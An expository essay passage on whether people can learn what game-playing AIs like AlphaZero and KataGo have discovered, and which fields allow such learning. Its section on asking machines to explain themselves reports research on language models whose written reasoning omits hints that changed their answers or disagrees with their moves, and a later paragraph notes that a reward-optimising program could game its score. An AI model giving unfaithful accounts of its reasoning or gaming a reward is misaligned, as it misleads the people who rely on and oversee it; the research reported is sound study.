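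In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, a language model turned a description of a game into a program that could search ahead, and could also write an evaluation function for the search. The resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. But the program mostly states the rules of the game, and much of its strength comes from calculation, so a readable program can win by searching without putting any strategic knowledge into words.

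In *CodeClash* (2025), language models repeatedly revised programs that competed with one another in games. The best models lost every round against a program written by an expert human programmer. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result may be out of date.

Nobody seems to have published a decision tree or a readable program that judges chess or Go positions as well as the best networks. The closest thing in chess is still Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation, which was weaker than the network that replaced it. A language model might be able to improve the hand-written evaluation by testing thousands of changes. If the improved version matched the network, its length would be the best evidence yet of whether people could learn the network's knowledge.

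## Whether people can learn what the machine has found

An apprentice can learn a skill from a master who cannot explain it, so people might learn something from a network even if nobody can write it down as rules. The most direct test so far is in chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. They released a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, in 2023.

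### Finding an idea that has no name

A linear probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an idea that no person has had. Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of human labels. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many lines of play, then chooses one and rejects the others. If the chosen line follows a plan, the network's activity along it should differ consistently from its activity along a rejected line.

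To find that difference, they looked for a list of weights **v**, one for each number in a layer, that would

minimise Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*v*<sub>*i*</sub>| such that **v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ **v** · **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> for every *t* up to the end of the line.

Here **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the layer's activity after *t* moves of the chosen line, and **z**<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity after *t* moves of the rejected one. Minimising the total size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, so the result, called a concept vector, depends on only a few of the layer's numbers. (A list of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so the computation presumably also requires some minimum gap.)

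Suppose a layer has three numbers and the minimum gap is 1. After one move, its activity is (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected line. After two moves, it is (4, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 1). The smallest weights that give a gap of at least 1 both times are (0.5, 0, 0), because the first number is higher by 2 on the chosen line both times, while the other two are not consistently higher. The concept is whatever the first number measures, which nobody knows at this stage.

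The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers. To determine the weights on these numbers, they added conditions from rejected lines that branched off later in the chosen line. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have picked between them arbitrarily. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality in the conditions. They used positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. If an idea separates two versions this strong, AlphaZero probably learned it late.

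### Which ideas were worth teaching

Many concept vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues checked whether each concept could be taught to a weaker network. They collected positions where the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. The student was the latest earlier copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the full network's top move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the full network's policy on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

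This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For each remaining concept, the student learned as much about it from fifty passes through a small set of positions as from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Training on these positions also improved the student's play in random positions more than training on random positions did. The positions may just be very good training material in general, so the student's progress is only partial evidence that each set contains one distinct idea.

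The next filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games, and found the main directions in which the layer's activity varied for each. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from the first *k* directions:

novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖**v** − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> β<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>human</sup>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖**v** − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> γ<sub>*i*</sub>**u**<sub>*i*</sub><sup>AZ</sup>‖².

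If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the novelty score is 0.2. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions left a smaller error for every *k* tested. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the teaching test, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those, leaving 17 or 18.

Both sets of directions describe activity in AlphaZero's network, so a high novelty score means only that human games seldom produce this kind of activity there. A grandmaster may still have had the idea but never had occasion to play it. Schut and colleagues used a numerical measure partly because they had no verbal descriptions to compare with existing chess ideas.

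### Four grandmasters and 13 concepts

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, the four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in total, which seems to count the repeated ones twice. Nobody told them what the concepts were or gave them labels for the puzzles.

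| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The journal version gives the last score as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's 44% both fit 7 of 16.)

Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for any set of scores that fits these totals. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

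In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn move to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This detour, which looks like a waste of time, makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop only because the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

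The blogger at Lichess doubts that the players lacked the concept. Grandmasters know how to provoke a weakness, and they may have missed the bishop move because they did not see the queen sacrifice at the end of the line. In that case AlphaZero was better at calculating, and the lesson would not help much in the next position. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't explain why the players did better on new puzzles, since a few worked solutions are unlikely to have improved a world-class player's calculation.

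Priming is a more likely explanation. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero made a strange-looking move, a player may start looking for such moves, and would then solve more puzzles without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think such experienced players look for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could have settled the question if other grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, much as the weaker network trained on random positions, and then tried the same final puzzles. But very few players are this strong, and each puzzle took them a long time.

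The scoring also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct, so grandmasters got no credit for equally good alternatives and could improve their scores just by learning to predict its moves. For these reasons, the experiment suggests but does not establish that the players learned new chess ideas.

### What the grandmasters could say afterwards

Even if they did, they learned from examples, as chess students usually do, because the researchers could not have given them a rule. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies. They say it is perhaps not clear exactly what the examples of the concept behind the bishop puzzle have in common. They also mapped that concept's connections to known concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links offer little guidance in a new position.

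In general, AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. A player could learn this in a minute but would still not know when to ignore material, which is the hard part. By contrast, a player can apply the values of the chess pieces to any exchange and get an answer.

The experiment is therefore consistent with the fourth premise, since people still could not state as rules what AlphaZero had acquired. But it counts against the stronger claim that such knowledge has to stay in the machine. Learning the knowledge may also be a step towards stating it. Ikuko Tanaka had to work alongside a baker before she could tell her engineers about the twist in the dough, and a grandmaster who has absorbed one of AlphaZero's ideas might eventually find words for it. One of the four had already begun to do this, explaining that a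 quiet queen move stopped a knight from advancing, protected a pawn and prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, though these were reasons for only one move in one position.

### Professional Go since AlphaGo

Go professionals have been learning from machines in this way for almost ten years. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, programs are now used throughout serious study, both to teach players and to review their games. A program like KataGo shows the moves it rates highest and estimates who is winning, but gives no reasons.

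In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) measured how professional Go play changed between 1950 and 2021. They analyzed 5.8 million moves, using the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. By this measure, professionals improved very little in 66 years, then sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other strong programs came out.

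Their play also became more original. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game in their data. That move should come later as the record of past games grows, but after AlphaGo it started coming earlier.

The link between novelty and quality is less simple than the paper's title suggests. Before AlphaGo, the move that departed from known play was on average 0.61 points worse on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, because these moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Professionals had learned to depart from known play with almost no loss of quality, but the new moves were still not better than the rest.

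The players seem to have learned more from the programs than memorised openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as an AlphaGo Zero-style program, which may well come from copying. But when Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of professionals' moves that matched KataGo's first choice, they found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games are unlike any earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

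These tests make it unlikely that players just recite whole openings, but they don't rule out memory for smaller patterns. A player can reproduce a corner sequence learned from a program even if the rest of the board is new. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice may be its second, or another program's first. Players who relied on such memory would still have learned something, since Chase and Simon found in chess that memory for local patterns is a large part of expertise. The difficult part is knowing which pattern suits the rest of the board.

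Using KataGo as the judge could also exaggerate the improvement. Players who study with programs will pick up some of their preferences, and when two moves are equally good, KataGo may rate the one programs favor more highly. But KataGo evaluates ordinary positions so much better than people do that this bias probably isn't the main reason for the improvement.

Something else that changed around 2017 could also have caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a study by Bilalić, Graf and Vaci of millions of moves by elite chess players, describes an earlier natural experiment in Go that helps rule this out. Players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time for Go, but they are the closest thing to a control group in any of this research. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci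 also cite a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that younger Go players improved much more than older ones.

Some of what players learned from the programs is easy to state. Teachers used to discourage invading a corner at the 3-3 point early in the game, because they thought it gave the opponent too much influence in return for a little territory. AlphaGo and its successors often invaded there, and professionals now do too. "You may invade at the 3-3 point in the opening" is an explicit rule that players learned from the programs, although when to invade still depends on the rest of the board. The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that people can state none of what the programs have learned, but it remains plausible for most of what makes them strong.

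### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's series against KataGo in July 2026 looks like a test of how much a person can learn from such programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. Shin won with a two-stone handicap. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that many experts had expected him to win at most one game, and that he had never beaten a program of that strength in practice, even with two stones.

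Broadcasters gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. That figure roughly means that his side would almost never lose if KataGo played both sides, which is different from Shin's own chance of winning. In the first game he was above 99% again when he made a mistake in the lower right corner, and he resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game he relied partly on memory. He and KataGo played out a corner sequence of more than 50 moves that programs had made popular, which settled about a quarter of the board within five minutes and left KataGo less room to catch up. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed the sequence without a mistake. But memory could not have won him the game, because at move 102 he cut a large white group in two and started a fight in the middle of the board, in a position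 nobody had seen before, although he had promised to avoid fighting. He won by 4.5 points, and in the third game his estimated chances never fell below 95%.

The series is much weaker evidence than the professional games or even the grandmaster experiment. A player with only a 30% chance of winning each such game would still have about a 22% chance of winning at least two out of three. Shin himself said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Nobody knows how he would have done without AI training, and no similar player without that training took the same test.

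The conditions also favoured Shin Jinseo. A match report in 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says he had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. He had also spent months studying KataGo, so he may have learned as much about his opponent as about Go. For example, he noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Knowing this helps a player protect a lead of 18.5 points, but it doesn't improve their judgement of positions.

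### Asking a machine to explain itself

KataGo cannot explain its moves. A language model can write fluent commentary on them, but that commentary may not reflect why the engine chose them. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2025), Jaechang Kim and colleagues used linear probes to find which concepts mattered most to a chess network's evaluation of a move, then gave these concepts and the engine's assessment to a language model. Human judges found the resulting commentary more accurate than what the language model wrote without this information. But the probes depend on concepts that people have already labelled, so this method would miss the kind of idea that Schut and colleagues were looking for.

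If such commentary mentions a fork, a program can confirm that the fork is on the board, and an engine can confirm that a threat works. People or another language model can rate how clear and relevant the commentary is. But a true and clear comment may still be useless in the next position. For example, "White gains space on the queenside" could be true of many good moves and many bad ones.

A harder test would repeat the teaching experiment with words instead of examples. Weaker players or programs would read an explanation of the concept and then try new puzzles. If they improved as much as those who had studied the examples, the explanation would have stated the concept successfully. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a concept found in a superhuman game program.

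The explanation would not have to describe how the network works, since counting each liberty once is a correct rule for Go even if KataGo's network does something else. But someone who wants to find out what a machine has learned by asking it needs a faithful answer, one that gives the reasons that produced the machine's choice. The best evidence on whether such answers are faithful comes from language models, which can both answer a question and explain the answer.

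In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another computed the last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. When they asked the model how it had done this, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as schoolchildren do. That rule is correct, but the network had not used it. Polanyi's cyclist similarly rides well with a wrong theory of balance.

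The reasoning a model writes out before answering can leave out what influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better.

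METR, which tests AI models, objected in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the hints were too easy, because a model can use a simple hint without reasoning about it. When its researchers made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model was using the hint.

If this holds for games, a language model's account of its calculations should be more trustworthy than its account of its judgement. Working out a long line of moves is easier in writing, so the writing has to contain the calculation. But the model can judge one position better than another in a single pass through the network, then write down any reason that sounds right. Human experts can also give plausible reasons that don't reflect how they made a judgement, which makes it hard for interviewers to learn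 how they did.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) provides some direct evidence from chess by comparing ways of training a language model to play. The strongest player was first trained to name the best move immediately and then rewarded for good moves, but its written reasoning often did not agree with the move it played. A model trained first on sequences of several moves played about as well, and its reasoning did agree with its moves. That is encouraging, but a model can write reasons that fit its move and still have chosen the move for some other reason.

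## Which other fields allow this kind of learning

Chess and Go give a learning program several advantages that are rare elsewhere. Every game ends in an indisputable result. A program can easily play millions of games, and its losses hurt no one. The rules stay fixed, and they define the game completely, so what a network learns in simulation still applies on a real board against a human player such as Lee Sedol. Many fields in which experts rely on intuition lack at least one of these advantages.

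### What people need to learn a skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled experts such as firefighters, while Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals. But they agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide, and that trust depends on two conditions. What the expert can observe must have a stable connection to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

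Chess meets both conditions, and so does poker, because good bets pay off over time despite the luck. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet them, and in a long study by Philip Tetlock, experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He was usually right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

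These conditions overlap with what games provide. A clear result gives unequivocal feedback, games that are easy to repeat give practice, and fixed rules keep the connections stable. The simulator has no counterpart among these conditions, since people mostly practise on the real thing.

Machines that learn by self-play need far more practice than people do. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, which would be 10,000 games at an hour each. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first run. A field can therefore give people enough experience to become experts and still be much too slow for a machine that learns by trial and error. But the machine does not need rapid feedback. It can learn from a result that arrives after 200 moves if it plays enough games.

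Kahneman and Klein also describe nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned these cues into a training programme. Like the chick sexers' rule, the nurses' unstated knowledge could be put into words.

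If Kahneman and Klein are right, any genuine skill that people cannot put into words relies on reliable cues. A machine could in principle learn from the same cues, but in practice it would need enough examples or trials.

Machines also do well where the cues are weak, mainly because they are more consistent than people, who often judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical method was better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8. A formula can predict loan defaults slightly better than a bank officer in this way without discovering a strategy the way AlphaZero did.

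Four cases, in order of distance from Go, put the conditions to the test:

| Case | Result | Trials | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Clear | Cheap | Exact |
| Fusion plasma | Clear once engineers set targets | Cheap only in simulation | Approximate |
| Formal proof | Clear | Cheap | Not needed |
| Sepsis treatment | Survival, which also depends on much else | Expensive and risky | None |

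### Stratego and hidden information

Stratego has all the advantages of Go except that the players cannot see everything. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks on a 10-by-10 board. A player finds out what an enemy piece is only when two pieces meet in battle, which the higher rank usually wins. Whoever captures the enemy flag wins. There are more than 10³³ ways to arrange one side's pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker.

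Hidden information makes it harder to say what a good move is. In chess, a player can choose the move that leads to the best position. In Stratego, the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, since an opponent who expects every attack to be a bluff will not be fooled.

The simplest example is matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. If the first usually shows heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then switches to tails and the second to heads, so two programs that learn by playing each other can keep switching and never settle on a policy. The solution is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

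DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, avoids the circling by changing the reward. If player *i* chooses action *a* and the opponent *j* chooses *b*, player *i* receives

*r*<sub>i</sub>(*a*, *b*) − η log(π<sub>i</sub>(*a*) / ρ<sub>i</sub>(*a*)) + η log(π<sub>j</sub>(*b*) / ρ<sub>j</sub>(*b*)),

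where *r*<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary reward, π is a player's current policy, ρ is a fixed reference policy and η sets the size of the adjustment. A player pays a charge for an action it chooses more often than the reference policy does, and gains when the opponent does the same. This makes learning settle down instead of circling. The program then uses the policies it has settled on as the new reference and repeats the process.

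In Perolat and colleagues' matching pennies example, η is 0.2 and both players' reference policy is to show heads 99.9% of the time. In the first round, one player settles on heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% after the second round, and 48% and 50% after the third, close to the equilibrium.

DeepNash learned Stratego entirely from self-play and used no search. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the game's largest online platform, and reached third place in the rankings, which is expert level but not superhuman.

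*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that adds search. One network proposes moves and predicts results, much like AlphaZero's. Another, the belief network, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate many possible versions of the board, plays out candidate moves on them, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did well. In the match described below, it ran 1,000 of these playouts, each 40 moves long, in an average of 1.26 seconds.

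Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned an extra $100 for each win, so he had good reason to look for weaknesses. But the adversary that beat KataGo trained on a huge number of games, and 20 games are too few to rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos. According to Sokota and colleagues, Ataraxos trained on 163 million games for a few thousand dollars, and its computing cost was about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's.

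A program for Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information, gives similar evidence. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes how the program was trained for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

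Hidden information is therefore no longer a good reason to think a field is out of reach, but these programs still relied on simulators. Straka and colleagues' simulator produces over 40 million frames a second. The belief network needs a simulator too, because it learns to guess hidden pieces by checking each guess against the true arrangement. A negotiator, by contrast, usually doesn't find out what the other side would have accepted. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

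### Fusion plasma and an imperfect simulator

A tokamak is a ring-shaped experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, an extremely hot gas of charged particles, away from its walls. Engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and must redo much of this work for a new shape.

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, reported in *Nature* that a single neural network could control the plasma in a tokamak. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second. An experiment on the real tokamak lasts at most about three seconds, and the machine then needs some fifteen minutes to cool down. The network could not have learned there by trial and error, because 4.9 million trials would take 140 years.

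The network learned in a physics simulator instead, with a reward for keeping the plasma close to the engineers' targets. Because the simulator was not exact, the researchers randomly varied uncertain physical quantities during training, so that the network could not depend on one guess about their values. They also added noise and delays like those of the real sensors, and penalised the network for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

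The controllers then worked on the real tokamak without further adjustment. In one test, the average error in the plasma's shape was under a centimetre. The researchers also produced unusual shapes, including two plasmas in the chamber at once. So a simulator does not have to match reality exactly if its designers know roughly where it goes wrong.

When no suitable simulator exists, researchers sometimes try to learn one from records. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues trained a controller to avoid a type of instability that can end an experiment at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Their simulator was a network trained on past experiments there. The controller worked in tests on the real machine, but such a simulator cannot be relied on in conditions far from those in its records.

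Plasma control is better evidence about simulators than about knowledge that experts cannot state, because engineers already had working controllers for ordinary plasma shapes, could explain them, and could state their goals in numbers. For a business strategy or a piece of writing, defining success may be most of the difficulty.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians often sense which approach will work before they can say why. Proof search tests whether a machine can learn this sense when its attempts are scored without error. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. A proof found on a computer is as valid as any other, so the result doesn't have to be transferred from a simulation to the real world.

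In self-play, a program always faces an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics has no opponent, so a program that proves theorems needs a supply of problems, some of them just within its reach. For AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Silver and Sutton (2025) say in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the program started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more.

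In AlphaProof's search, a position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a step in the proof. Each step subtracts one point, so a position's value is an estimate of how many steps are left. This is a judgement of how promising an approach looks, much like a chess player's judgement of a position.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved a fourth, it scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

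The resulting proof is completely explicit, with every step on the page, but the judgement that found it is still in the network's parameters. A mathematician can learn from the proof why the theorem is true, but not how AlphaProof chose each step over thousands of others or what to try on the next problem. The same is often true of proofs by people, who leave out their false starts. For many purposes this hardly matters, since anyone who wants to use the theorem needs only the proof.

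Only some of the work in OpenAI's latest release has such a check. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which it describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Mathematicians have had almost no time to read the manuscripts, so the results without Lean proofs are only claims for now. Even when there is a Lean proof, someone has to confirm that the statement it proves matches the one in the manuscript.

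Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. A program could produce millions of correct but useless theorems. Choosing a good question is at least as hard to reduce to rules as finding a proof, and there is no automatic way to score the choice.

### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a program that learned a dosing policy from records of 17,083 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital.

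The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's treatment into four-hour periods, and used 48 measurements to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. In each state the program could choose from 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluids with one of five levels of vasopressors. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. From the records, the researchers estimated how likely each action was to lead from one state to another. The program then worked backwards from the outcomes to find the best action in each state, much as Thompson had done for chess endings.

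Thompson knew exactly where each move led, whereas Komorowski and colleagues could only estimate the effects of treatments from what doctors had happened to do. If doctors hardly ever gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records contained almost no evidence of its effects, and the program could not try it to find out. AlphaGo Zero learned not to fill in its own eyes by doing so and losing, but a program cannot be allowed to learn that way with patients.

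For the same reason, the researchers had to test the policy on records too. They gave more weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the AI Clinician would have. The weight for one patient is a product over all the decisions,

*w* = ∏<sub>t</sub> π<sub>AI</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>doctors</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>),

where each factor compares how likely the program and the doctors were to choose the treatment that the patient actually received. One clear disagreement makes the weight tiny. Suppose the doctors agree with the program 80% of the time. Over 18 decisions, they agree throughout for only 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8%, of patients. In a test group of 3,400, the estimate would rest mostly on about 60 people.

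By this estimate, the program's policy was better than the doctors'. Komorowski and colleagues also checked the policy on 79,073 stays at other American hospitals and found that mortality was lowest when the doses patients received matched the program's recommendations. On average, the program recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than doctors gave.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues argued in 2018 that such comparisons can be seriously misleading. In sepsis records from the same Boston database, they found that survival could appear similarly linked to receiving the recommended dose even when the recommendations made no medical sense, such as random doses or no treatment. The sickest patients receive the most drugs and are also the most likely to die, so a large gap between the recommended and actual doses may only show that a patient was very sick. Researchers can adjust for what is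 in the records, but not for unrecorded information that a doctor may have acted on.

No one seems to have published a randomised trial of the AI Clinician, but two large trials have tested the general direction of its advice. In CLASSIC, published in 2022, 1,554 patients with septic shock received either restricted or standard amounts of fluid, and 42.3% and 42.1%, respectively, had died after 90 days. In CLOVERS, published in 2023, 1,563 patients received either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid. Mortality was 14.0% and 14.9%, respectively, a difference well within chance. The trials don't support the idea that patients in general would do better with the treatment the AI Clinician tends to recommend, but they don't refute the system either, because it adapts its doses to each patient.

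Nurses and doctors in intensive care both deal with dangerous infections, but they get different feedback. A nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out from a blood test whether she was right. A doctor who chooses a dose sees only what happened with that dose, and the patient might have died or recovered anyway. A machine that learns from the doctors' records has the same difficulty. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for cases where the same profession has real skill at one task and little at another.

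### Whether experience will be enough

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), think these limits are temporary. They argue that a program trained to imitate people, or to please human judges, cannot discover strategies that those people would undervalue. To find such strategies, they say, a program needs rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as exam results, energy use or the strength of a new material. They admit that earlier programs like AlphaZero did not progress from simulated problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems, but they expect programs that learn continually from real experience to do so.

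When goals are unclear, they propose learning the reward as well. If a user asks for help getting fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This might work for fitness, but a program optimising any such score could find ways to raise it that nobody wanted, and the user might not notice until much later. For example, an educational assistant rewarded for exam results could teach to the exam.

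Others expect progress to depend on how easy it is to check the work. The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in 2025 that it is easier to train an AI on a task if people agree on what a good answer is and a computer can check many answers quickly and with little noise. Formal proofs meet these requirements almost perfectly, while sepsis treatment meets hardly any of them.

Without a simulator, a program gets fewer trials and also has more trouble working out which of its actions led to a result. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that learning only from a final result is extremely inefficient. AlphaGo Zero's search largely avoided this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, but the program could search only because it knew what each move would do. In the real world, a program would first have to learn to predict the consequences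 of its actions. Silver and Sutton propose this, and MuZero did it for board games and Atari, though it had millions of easily generated games to learn from.

Sutton and Khurram Javed argued in 2024 that the world is always far larger than any program's model of it, so programs have to keep learning as they go. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual". He does not claim that good simulators are coming, so the disagreement is mainly about whether programs can get real experience fast enough. If each user of an app with five million users tried one recommendation, the app could collect as many trials as AlphaGo Zero's first run had games. Trials can't be pooled this way for a decision that comes up once a decade, such as how to respond to a particular war.

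Silver has started a company to pursue his view. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, and in September it announced six more founders, three of whom had worked with Silver on a program for the video game StarCraft II (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). It aims to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but the company does not seem to have published any results yet.

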